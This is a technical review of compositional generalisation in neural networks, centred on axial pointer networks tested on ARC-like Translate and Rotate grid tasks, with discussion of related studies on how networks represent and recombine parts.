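ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the fixed grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. The best models scored below 1% at launch. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100% with a special test setup.

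High scores on the two earlier versions may not show that a model can learn entirely new rules. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that leading models have trained on very many ARC-like tasks, whether or not their developers intended this. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's numbering of colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. Developers can have a model generate tasks, check the solutions automatically and train on the results, potentially millions of times. For a model trained this way, a hidden ARC task may be closer to a new example of a familiar kind of task than to a new rule.

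## Axial pointer networks: six architectures on held-out combinations

Dimitriadis and Samothrakis built two ARC-like tasks in which every combination of parts is known, then compared six networks on combinations kept out of training. Four follow existing designs: an MLP, a convolutional network (CNN), a Transformer and a model that divides images into objects. The other two are their own axial pointer networks, the APN and the APLN, which build their output by copying cells from the input. The APLN solved one task completely, including the combination furthest from the training data, but no network did well on the hardest test in the other task.

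### Two tasks with eight combinations each

Each image is a grid of 32 × 32 cells in four colours. White marks unused space, black marks a rectangular canvas at least ten cells wide and high, and a single red or blue object lies on the canvas. Five of the networks also receive one bit that specifies which of two actions to perform, so, unlike an ARC solver, they don't have to infer the rule. The answer is the whole image after the action.

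In the Translate task, a square or a cross moves six cells left or six cells up. In the Rotate task, a pyramid or an angle turns by 90° or 180°. The object's size, its position and the canvas dimensions vary at random in all the data, so only shape, colour and action define the eight combinations in each task.

The networks train on four of these. The distance of any other combination is the number of properties in which it differs from the nearest training combination. This scheme comes from *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), which trained image generators on combinations of shape, colour and size. The generators learned to produce combinations at distance 1 before those at distance 2.

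| Translate | Rotate | Use |
|---|---|---|
| red square, up | red pyramid, 90° | training |
| red square, left | red pyramid, 180° | training |
| blue square, up | blue pyramid, 90° | training |
| red cross, up | red angle, 90° | training |
| blue square, left | blue pyramid, 180° | distance 1 |
| red cross, left | red angle, 180° | distance 1 |
| blue cross, up | blue angle, 90° | distance 1 |
| blue cross, left | blue angle, 180° | distance 2 |

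There is also a test at distance 0, which consists of new images of the four training combinations.

Every colour, shape and action occurs in training, so the tests at distances 1 and 2 measure systematic generalisation. But red squares are the only objects that move left in training. A network could therefore fit all the training data with an odd rule like the one in the toy language, moving red squares as instructed and everything else up. At distance 1, this rule is correct only for the blue cross moving up, which accounts for a third of the images if the three combinations are equally common. At distance 2, it is always wrong.

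### Why every cell has to be correct

An output counts as correct only if the whole image is right. Scoring cells separately would overstate performance. Suppose a 7 × 7 square should move six cells left, staying on the canvas throughout. A network that returned the input unchanged would get 42 cells wrong where the square was and 42 where it should be, but the other 940 of the 1,024 cells, or 92%, would be right.

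The two measures can also differ greatly for trained networks. *On-the-fly Weight Generation* (2026) tested networks on a one-dimensional version of ARC, in which each puzzle is a row of coloured cells. The networks learned transformations such as shifting and filling separately, then had to apply two in succession, in ten pairings missing from the training data. Networks given a task label got 67.7% of cells right on average, but only one complete row in 2,000. Without the label, they got 75.5% of cells and 20 complete rows right. In one pairing, hollowing out a shape and then shifting it, they got 85.2% of cells right but no complete rows.

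Under the strict measure, an image with one wrong cell scores the same as an unrecognisable one, so interpreting a score of 0% requires looking at the errors as well.

### One trunk and two ways to copy

Both pointer networks cut the grid into patches and pass them through ten gMLP layers, which mix positions using fixed learned weights. The action bit selects one of two learned vectors, which the network joins to its representation of the image. A small MLP, the control MLP, combines the two, and a final dense layer turns the result into scores for where to copy from.

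The APN chooses a source for each output cell. It has 32 scores for the source row and 32 for the source column, so it needs 1,024 × 64 = 65,536 scores in all. If r and c are the chosen row and column, then

output(i, j) = input(r(i, j), c(i, j))

The APLN moves whole lines. It chooses one source row for each output row and one source column for each output column, which takes 32 × 32 scores for the rows and the same number for the columns, or 2,048 in all:

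output(i, j) = input(r(i), c(j))

For example, an object might occupy columns 8 and 9 of a canvas ten cells wide. To move it six cells left, the APLN can point column 2 to column 8, column 3 to column 9, and columns 8 and 9 to an empty column such as column 1. All rows and the remaining columns can point to themselves. The APN can produce the same image, but it has to select the correct pointer separately for each cell in columns 2, 3, 8 and 9.

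The APN can express every rearrangement that the APLN can, and many more. But the APLN makes only 64 choices per image, 32 for rows and 32 for columns, while the APN makes 2,048. If each choice were right 99.9% of the time and errors were independent, the APLN would make every choice correctly for 94% of images and the APN for 13%. The APLN does have far fewer chances to get an image wrong, but these figures exaggerate its advantage, because a wrong pointer doesn't change the output if it lands on a cell of the right colour, and most of the grid is white or black.

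The APN and APLN compute their pointer scores with a dense layer rather than by matching queries with keys, although Dimitriadis and Samothrakis describe both networks as attention-based. Each score has its own weights in that layer, whereas the original pointer network scores every input position with the same parameters. The two networks are therefore closer to MLP mixing than to axial attention, and they have the same limits as MLP mixing on reusing a rule at new positions or on larger grids. They are "axial" only in that they choose rows and columns separately.

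### A model that divides the image into objects

The slot-based model comes from *Im-Promptu* (2023). It builds on SLATE, which learns to represent an image as a few vectors called slots, ideally one per object, and to redraw the image from them. This might help with recombination, because a network that represents the object separately from the canvas could apply a familiar action to an unfamiliar object.

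This model doesn't receive the action bit, so it has to discover the rule from solved examples, as in ARC. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis gave it two solved image pairs with each question. They used three slots, presumably for the object, the canvas and the unused space. SLATE first learned to represent the images over 30,000 steps, and the model was then trained on the task for 150 passes through 80,000 examples.

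The example pairs come from the same set of combinations as the question. At distance 2 that set contains only one combination, so both examples in Translate show a blue cross moving left. The slot-based model therefore saw the held-out combination solved twice before it answered, and none of the other networks had this advantage.

### Results on Translate and Rotate

The MLP, CNN, Transformer and both pointer networks all scored 100% on new images of the training combinations, but their scores on held-out combinations differed widely.

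| Network | Parameters | How it produces the output | Correct images, Translate at distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 6.2 million | computes every cell's colour | 0% |
| CNN | 4.5 million | computes every cell's colour | 0% |
| Transformer | 4.6 million | computes every cell's colour | 0% |
| Slot-based model | 5.5 million | redraws the image from slots | 0% |
| APN | 4.4 million | copies a source cell to each cell | in between |
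| APLN | 4.4 million | copies whole rows and columns | 100% |

At distance 1, the APLN again got every Translate image right, while the Transformer got about 40%. Network size can't explain the gap, since the APLN has slightly fewer parameters than the Transformer and the MLP has the most.

No network did well on Rotate at distance 2. In an earlier version of the study, the APN produced no correct images in this setting. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis also trained larger versions of the APN and APLN on Rotate, but still report near-perfect generalisation on only one of the two tasks.

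The models' errors differed in ways the scores don't show. The MLP's images of held-out combinations barely resembled the right answer. On Translate at distance 1, the CNN nearly always drew the right object in the wrong place. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis explain that it had learned only the actions it had seen for each type of object, which is what the odd rule predicts. In the other tests of new combinations, the CNN's incorrect images were as shapeless as the MLP's.

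The Transformer usually performed the right action on something close to the right object, with a few cells missing or added. At distance 2 some of these cells also had the wrong colour, which never happened at distance 1. In Translate, the colour errors appeared only when blue crosses had to move left. They can't be due to blue crosses being new, since the distance-1 test also contains them.

The pointer networks' errors on Translate were also small, usually a few cells missing or added. On Rotate, they copied cells almost at random around where the object should have been. They never drew a blue cell in an image of a red object, or the reverse, because the input had no such cell to copy.

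The MLP and the Transformer both scored 0% on Translate at distance 2, but they failed in very different ways. The Transformer largely combined the new object with the right action but could not draw the result exactly. Copying makes exact drawing much easier, so some of the APLN's lead over the Transformer probably comes from drawing more precisely rather than from being better at choosing which action to apply.

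### Why moving whole lines suits Translate

To output a blue cross, a copying network only has to select where to copy from, because copying preserves colour and shape. If a red square and a blue cross have the same size and position on the same canvas, the same pointers move either of them left. The held-out combination therefore needs no pointers beyond those already needed in training.

Those pointers hardly depend on the image. Wherever the object is, each output column can copy the column six places to its right, except near the right-hand edge of the canvas, where it must copy an empty column instead. Moving up works the same way with rows. The action bit selects which of the two sets of pointers to use.

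All the columns of a square look alike, so the network can't learn from a single training image of a red square moving left which column to copy into which place. A network that mixed up the columns would still draw a perfect square, but it would scramble a cross. The variety of positions and sizes in the training images probably prevents this. Away from the canvas's edge, six is the only fixed offset that works for squares of every size in every position, and it also keeps the columns of a cross in order.

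The APLN could in principle still have learned the odd rule of moving only red squares left, because its gMLP layers take in the object's colour and shape, but its perfect score shows that it didn't. The APN's small errors suggest that it usually chose the correct direction too, so the restriction to whole lines may have helped mainly by reducing stray cells.

### Whether Rotate was out of reach

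A natural explanation for the contrast, that moving rows and columns can produce translations but not rotations, holds only for some shapes. A shape can be written as rows of digits, with 1 for the object, 0 for the background and a slash between rows. A small pyramid is 010/111, and a quarter turn clockwise makes it 10/11/10.

The APLN can produce this by taking rows 1, 2 and 1 of the original to get 010/111/010, then taking columns 2 and 1 of the result to get 10/11/10. A taller pyramid, 00100/01110/11111, works the same way with rows 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and columns 3, 2, 1.

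Moving whole lines can't rotate the zigzag 011/110 by a quarter turn. The rotated shape, 10/11/01, has three different non-empty rows, but the original has only two. All output rows use the same choice of columns, so two output rows that copy the same source row must be identical, and the number of different non-empty rows can't increase.

However, Rotate uses a pyramid and an angle, and an angle is easy to turn. If it has the form 10/11, a quarter turn clockwise swaps the rows to give 11/10, and a half turn swaps both the rows and the columns to give 11/01. Reversing the order of the rows and columns that an object occupies gives a half turn of any shape. If the shapes look as their names suggest and the whole object is visible, the APLN can express every answer in the task, including the one at distance 2.

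| Shape and turn | Whole-line moves that produce it | Colours seen in training |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid, 90° | rows 1, 2, 1 and columns 2, 1 | red and blue |
| Pyramid, 180° | reverse the rows | red |
| Angle, 90° | reverse the rows | red |
| Angle, 180° | reverse the rows and the columns | none |

The table suggests a different reason for the APLN's failure. The same action needs different moves for different shapes, so what the network learns about turning a pyramid doesn't carry over to an angle. The half turn of an angle is also the only case that requires reversing both rows and columns, and no training image needs both reversals.

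The APN has no such excuse. A half turn about the centre (a, b) follows one rule for every shape:

output(i, j) = input(2a − i, 2b − j)

But these pointers depend on where the object is. If the object starts one column further right, every source column shifts by two, so a fixed offset doesn't work here as it does in Translate. The dense layer has no built-in way to apply this formula and must learn the scores for every output cell. The pointer networks learned them for the training combinations, where they reached 100%, but not for new ones.

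The training data may also be ambiguous for all six networks. Only red pyramids make a half turn in training, and if the pyramid is symmetrical from left to right, turning it by 180° gives the same image as flipping it upside down. A network that learned the second action as "flip" would get every training image right but fail on the angle, because flipping 10/11 gives 11/10 instead of 11/01. It could therefore score 0% at distance 2 even if it applied its rule consistently to new colours and shapes.

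The reported errors don't look like clean flips. The pointer networks scattered cells, and the Transformer's images were close to the correct turn, so the ambiguity can't fully explain the errors. Researchers could remove the ambiguity by training the half turn on a shape with no mirror symmetry, such as an angle with one long arm and one short one.

### Other differences between the networks

The APN and the APLN are the closest comparison in the study because they share the same trunk, but they differ in more than how they copy. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis cut the APN's control layer to 32 units, presumably to keep the network's size in line with the others. Connecting those 32 units to the APN's 65,536 scores takes about 2.1 million weights, almost half of the network. The same number of weights would connect 1,024 units to the APLN's 2,048 scores.

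The APN therefore has to compress the action, the canvas dimensions and the object's position into 32 numbers before it chooses its pointers. It still scored 100% on familiar combinations, but this bottleneck may have made its pointers less exact on new ones. Larger versions could help test this, but they were run only on Rotate, and the gap between the two networks is clearest on Translate.

The other comparisons change both the trunk and the output method. The Transformer uses self-attention and computes colours, while the APLN uses gMLP layers and copies lines. Testing a Transformer that ends in the APLN's copying layer would show how much of the APLN's success comes from that layer alone. The effect could be large, as it was when Ontañón and colleagues added a copy decoder to a Transformer.

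The split also mixes up how new a combination is with how rare its parts are. Three of the four training combinations in Translate use "up" and one uses "left", so if the combinations are equally common, three quarters of the training images move up. Colour and shape have the same imbalance, with three red combinations to one blue and three squares to one cross. The distance-2 test uses a blue cross moving left, which combines the rarer value of all three properties. A network might fail on it partly because it was trained on fewer examples of each value. Showing red squares moving left three times as often would balance the actions without adding a combination. Lake and Baroni took a similar precaution when they repeated the command "jump".

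The comparison may also depend on tuning. The researchers searched only a few settings, and because the networks already scored 100% at distance 0, they could not use that test to choose better ones. They assume that other settings would not drastically change how the networks compare, which is doubtful given how much settings mattered on COGS. The distance-1 images could serve as the easier development set that Csordás and colleagues recommend, with the distance-2 images reserved for the final test.

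The slot-based model's settings follow the original publication as closely as possible, although that publication used different images. The model's score of 0% is striking given the two solved examples it received, but it also has to redraw all 1,024 cells from three slots. A small drawing error would make the whole image wrong even if the model had inferred the right rule, so it is unclear from the score alone whether the inference or the drawing failed.

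Finally, two colours and two shapes give a network very little evidence about which properties matter. In Translate, the training data shows that colour and shape make no difference to moving up, but it doesn't show this for moving left. Nobody has tried the kind of varied training data that helped Moisio and colleagues' Transformers. Here, that would mean including objects of many more colours and shapes moving left, while still holding out blue crosses. If the Transformer then moved blue crosses correctly, its 0% would reflect the narrow set of four training combinations more than a limitation of self-attention.

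## Whether correct answers show compositional representations

The APLN got every Translate image right, including those of the held-out blue cross moving left, but Dimitriadis and Samothrakis deny that this makes it compositional. Their argument depends on a distinction between compositional behaviour and compositional representation, which Moisio and colleagues take from McCurdy and others. A network behaves compositionally if it gives correct answers on new combinations. Its representations are compositional if it has separate internal parts, such as one for "blue" and one for "move left", that it can reuse in other combinations.

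The argument's first premise is that a systematic network should succeed on a range of tasks, as people and animals do, and not only on the task it was designed for. The second is that it should contain something like symbols, meaning a fairly small number of features that it can address and combine, instead of many that interact through weak correlations. The APLN fails on Rotate, and on Translate it moves the empty canvas along with the object. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that its accuracy comes from a bias they built in, the restriction to whole rows and columns, and not from parts it discovered.

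Failure on Rotate is little evidence of how the APLN solves Translate, just as someone who is bad at rotating shapes in their head may still understand "left". Every network that passes a held-out test also succeeds partly because of some bias, since the training data alone can't rule out the other answers. The built-in bias does show that the useful regularity came from the engineers rather than from training, but we would have to examine the network's internals to learn whether it has reusable parts.

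### Copying maps and the displacement measure

The last layer of an axial pointer network shows which input cell each output cell was copied from. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis display this as a copying map by giving each input cell a colour that encodes its row and column, then painting each output cell in the colour of its source. In the APLN's maps, whole rows and columns move together. The APN's maps also contain groups of neighbouring cells that move together, but the groups have noisy edges and don't correspond to objects.

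To put a number on this, they compare each cell's displacement with the one expected if only the object moved. The measure has an object part and a canvas part:

object part = (average of ‖p\* − p‖² over object cells) / R

canvas part = (average of ‖p\* − p‖² over canvas cells) / R

where p is the displacement the network applied and p\* is the expected one, which is zero for canvas cells. R is the average of ‖p_rand − p‖² over all these cells, where p_rand is the displacement under a random shuffle. A score of 0 means that every cell moved as expected. A score of 1 means that the network's displacements were as far from the expected ones as from random ones.

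In a strip of six cells, a red cell in position 5 has to move three places to the left. The two copying maps below both do this.

| Output cell | Correct colour | Source in map A | Source in map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | red | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | black | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | black | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | black | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | black | 6 | 6 |

Both maps produce the correct strip, and both have an object part of 0. For the five black cells, the squared errors in map A are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 0, an average of 0.2. In map B they are 9, 9, 0, 1 and 0, an average of 3.8. Averaged over all shuffles, R is 5.5 for both maps. Dividing each map's average squared error by R gives a canvas part of 0.04 for map A and 0.69 for map B.

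In most cases, the trained networks' object part was low, except for the APN on Rotate, and their canvas part was around 0.5. To validate the measure, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis wrote a function by hand that finds the object and moves it. Its object part was 0 on Translate and at most 0.005 on Rotate, and its canvas part was always 0. They take the networks' much higher canvas part as evidence that the networks don't distinguish the object from the canvas.

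### Why an unexpected map can give the right image

All black cells look the same, so a network can fill a black cell by copying any other black cell. The same is true of the cells within a one-colour object. The training loss compares only the output colours with the correct ones, so it is the same for map A and map B. The canvas part therefore penalises a network for a choice that the task leaves open. This is similar to the chains of functions that Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalent, where different procedures also give the same output.

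If the measure counts the cells that the object leaves behind, a copying network can't match the handwritten function's score. In the example, output cell 5 has to copy from another cell because its own input is red, whereas the handwritten function can paint the vacated cells black.

The canvas part of the measure also does not track accuracy. The APLN kept the canvas almost still on Rotate at distances 1 and 2, where its accuracy was low, but scored much worse on this part on Translate, where it got every image right.

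Moving the canvas along with the object wouldn't fully explain a score of 0.5 either. On a canvas of 21 × 21 cells, about the average size, the squared distance between two random cells averages about 147. Shifting everything by six cells would therefore give a canvas part of about 36/147, or 0.25. The higher score suggests that many canvas cells copy from black cells further away, as expected when training doesn't favour any particular source.

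The object part is more informative because the networks mostly moved the object's cells in an orderly way, even though the loss does not depend on which red cell goes where within a square. Researchers could learn more by comparing maps between combinations. For example, a network with a reusable "move left" operation should use the same pointers for the cells shared by a red square and a blue cross in the same place. Different pointers would suggest that it handles the two cases separately, even if both images are correct.

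A new experiment could settle whether these networks can separate an object from its background. Each cell would carry a distinct mark, such as a random number, which the network would have to reproduce along with the colour. The object's marks would move while the canvas's marks stayed in place. The cells that the object leaves would need a standard blank mark, which the network could copy from a spare cell. With these marks, only the expected map would give the right output.

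The APLN would fail this test even on familiar combinations, because it can't move an object left without also moving the canvas above and below it. The APN could pass in principle. If it also solved the held-out combinations, its untidy maps on the original task would probably reflect the freedom that task allows. If it solved only the training combinations, Dimitriadis and Samothrakis would have much stronger evidence for their conclusion.

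### Compositionality as compression

The second premise draws on a definition proposed by Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*. They start from Kolmogorov complexity, K(Z), which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a set of representations Z. They assume that this program first writes a "sentence" of discrete symbols for each representation, then uses a function f to turn the sentences into vectors. If W is the set of sentences, the compositionality of Z is

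C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W)

where K(Z|W) is the length of the second step, including corrections for any errors that f makes. The score is high when the representations are varied but a simple rule can build them from symbols.

For example, ten words can form 1,000 three-word sentences. If each sentence has an unrelated vector, f has to be a table of 1,000 vectors. If each sentence's vector is its three word vectors joined end to end, f needs only ten vectors and an instruction to join them.

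Equivariance and reusable modules raise the score because they make f shorter. Elmoznino and colleagues give the example of convolutional layers, which reuse the same weights across an image. Under the definition, it doesn't matter whether training or an engineer supplied this structure, so the APLN's built-in bias doesn't lower its score and might raise it.

But in practice the definition can't settle whether the representations are compositional, because C(Z) is uncomputable. Elmoznino and colleagues estimated only a variant of it, in cases where they already had the sentences, such as natural languages. The displacement measure is not an estimate of C(Z), and Dimitriadis and Samothrakis leave measuring complexity to future work.

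### Parts that a network represents but doesn't recombine

Kobayashi, Schug and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers compositionally generalize in-context?*, found a transformer that encoded which modules made up a new task but still failed to solve it. The tasks mix six modules in varying proportions, much like the tasks Redhardt and colleagues later gave to MLPs. The transformer reads solved examples of a task and predicts the answer for a new input. It fitted the training tasks fairly well but failed on held-out combinations of modules. Yet a linear decoder trained only on the training tasks could recover the mixture of modules in a held-out task from the transformer's vectors.

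The researchers then forced the network to separate identifying a task from carrying it out. In this version, the Transformer's output goes to a hypernetwork, a network that produces the weights of another network. The resulting small network computes the answer. This design did generalise to held-out combinations, and two further tests suggest that it had learned the modules:

- On control tasks that were not built from the modules, it failed completely, while the ordinary Transformer had modest success.
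- When the training tasks split the modules into groups that never appeared together, its performance on new combinations fell sharply. The ordinary Transformer was almost unaffected.

Kobayashi and colleagues also show how a Transformer with simplified attention could implement the hypernetwork's solution, so the failure seems to come from training rather than from a limit on what the architecture can represent. Their successful design mirrors how they generated the tasks, so, like the APLN, it depends on a built-in bias. The two further tests show that such a bias can lead a network to learn reusable parts.

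Networks can fail to generalise compositionally even when they receive the parts of the input separately. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025), networks receive separate horizontal and vertical coordinates and have to draw a blurred spot at the corresponding position. Standard networks often failed on held-out pairs of coordinates, and one drew overlapping copies of images from its training data.

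The slot-based model that Dimitriadis and Samothrakis tested may be another example. It is designed to represent objects separately, but on Translate at distance 2, 93% of its images had both the wrong shape and the wrong movement. It also got only about three quarters of the familiar images right, so some of its trouble was not due to recombination.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that networks may develop compositional representations only for the role-filler pairs that appeared in training. A network might then represent "hedgehog" properly as a subject but not as an object. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kobayashi and colleagues' decoder worked on combinations that were absent from the network's training. A network can fail on a new combination because it doesn't represent the combination properly, or because it doesn't use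 the representation it has.

### Finding parts by removing them

A decoder trained on a network's activations can show that they contain information, but not that the network uses it. Removing part of the network and measuring how much its performance drops gives more direct evidence of what it uses.

In *Break It Down*, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) trained networks to pick the odd one out of four images. In one task, three images show two shapes, one inside the other and touching it, while the fourth breaks this rule. The researchers then searched the trained network for a subnetwork, a subset of its weights, that could detect "inside" but not "touching". If the network handles the two conditions separately, removing this subnetwork should impair its performance on "inside" much more than on "touching".

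The results mostly fitted this prediction for both images and sentences, but the separation was sometimes partial. In a task that combined number and contact, for example, an image network used a small subnetwork for contact but handled number more diffusely.

Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so the method might find a working subnetwork even where the original network had none. Lepori and colleagues therefore ran the same search on randomly initialised networks. Three sets of results did not differ significantly from this control. Their evidence about Transformers comes only from BERT-Small, a small language model, because a Vision Transformer failed to learn the image tasks.

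The study didn't test held-out combinations, so it doesn't show whether separate subnetworks help with them. Lepori and colleagues also explain that wrong answers don't rule out compositional representations. A program that explicitly represents shape and colour may still label a blue circle as red if it assigns blue a very low prior probability.

In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) connected a model's internal parts more closely to generalisation. They trained a two-layer Transformer on random sequences in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens appears twice, so that the network could predict the second copy from the first. They tested it on sequences with 25-token segments and different token frequencies.

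After about 2,000 training steps, errors fell abruptly on both the familiar and the changed data. At the same time, the information that the first layer writes began to match what the second layer reads. The first layer's head passes each token's content to the next position. The second layer's head, called an induction head, then attends to an earlier position that has received the current token's content and copies the token there. A one-layer network never learned the rule. A two-layer network also failed to learn it within 20,000 steps when its training data contained fewer than about 740 different segments, although it could memorise a small set of them.

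Song and colleagues also removed 50 induction heads from each of several pretrained language models. Accuracy fell sharply on prompts that used arbitrary symbols in place of names or category labels. It fell much less on these prompts when they removed 50 random heads instead. Removing the induction heads made little difference on the ordinary versions of the same prompts.

Swapping the matrices that compute attention scores among the induction heads also did little harm, whereas substituting matrices from other heads did serious damage. This is good evidence for reusable parts, since several heads can read the same kind of information in the same way. But the tests change lengths, token frequencies and symbols, and do not deliberately hold out combinations of familiar parts.

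*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that large models use separate groups of components for different kinds of task. The paper compares these models with GPT-2 small, which fails most of the tasks, and concludes that the separation depends on a model being able to do them. But GPT-2 small is also hundreds of times smaller than the other models, so the comparison can't show that the separation causes the ability.

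### Whether compositional representations are necessary or sufficient

Moisio and colleagues describe compositional representations as necessary but not sufficient for compositional behaviour. The experiments with modules and blurred spots support the claim that such representations aren't sufficient, but the claim that they are necessary is harder to defend. When Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to output only the final answer, the networks got most "unseen" chains right if the training data contained an equivalent chain, and almost none otherwise. In principle, a large enough table of stored answers could pass any finite test without compositional representations.

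Testing more combinations makes alternatives such as a lookup table less plausible, because the table would have to grow exponentially with the number of parts that can be combined. Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network needs information about the modules to solve their tasks, but their proof doesn't show that the network stores or uses each module separately.

Behavioural tests can also reveal a lack of compositional structure without access to a network's internal states. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) re-examined Lake and Baroni's method of training on many small languages. It distinguishes three kinds of evidence: benchmark scores, more detailed behaviour, and a grammar recovered from the network's internal states. Using only the first two, it found systematic failures even within the range of tasks used for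 training. This supports Dimitriadis and Samothrakis's suspicion that high scores with this method don't require compositional representations.

Measures of internal structure could complement such tests if they predict success on untested combinations. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) proposes one, homomorphism error, which measures how well a network's representations preserve the structure of the expressions they stand for.

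For now, compositional representations seem neither sufficient for compositional behaviour nor strictly necessary for passing a particular test. A network of limited size that succeeds on a very wide range of new combinations must reuse something, but not necessarily the parts that researchers have in mind. The APLN, for example, reuses a shift of whole rows and columns, which works for any shape or colour on a plain canvas but would give the wrong image if the canvas had a pattern meant to stay in place.
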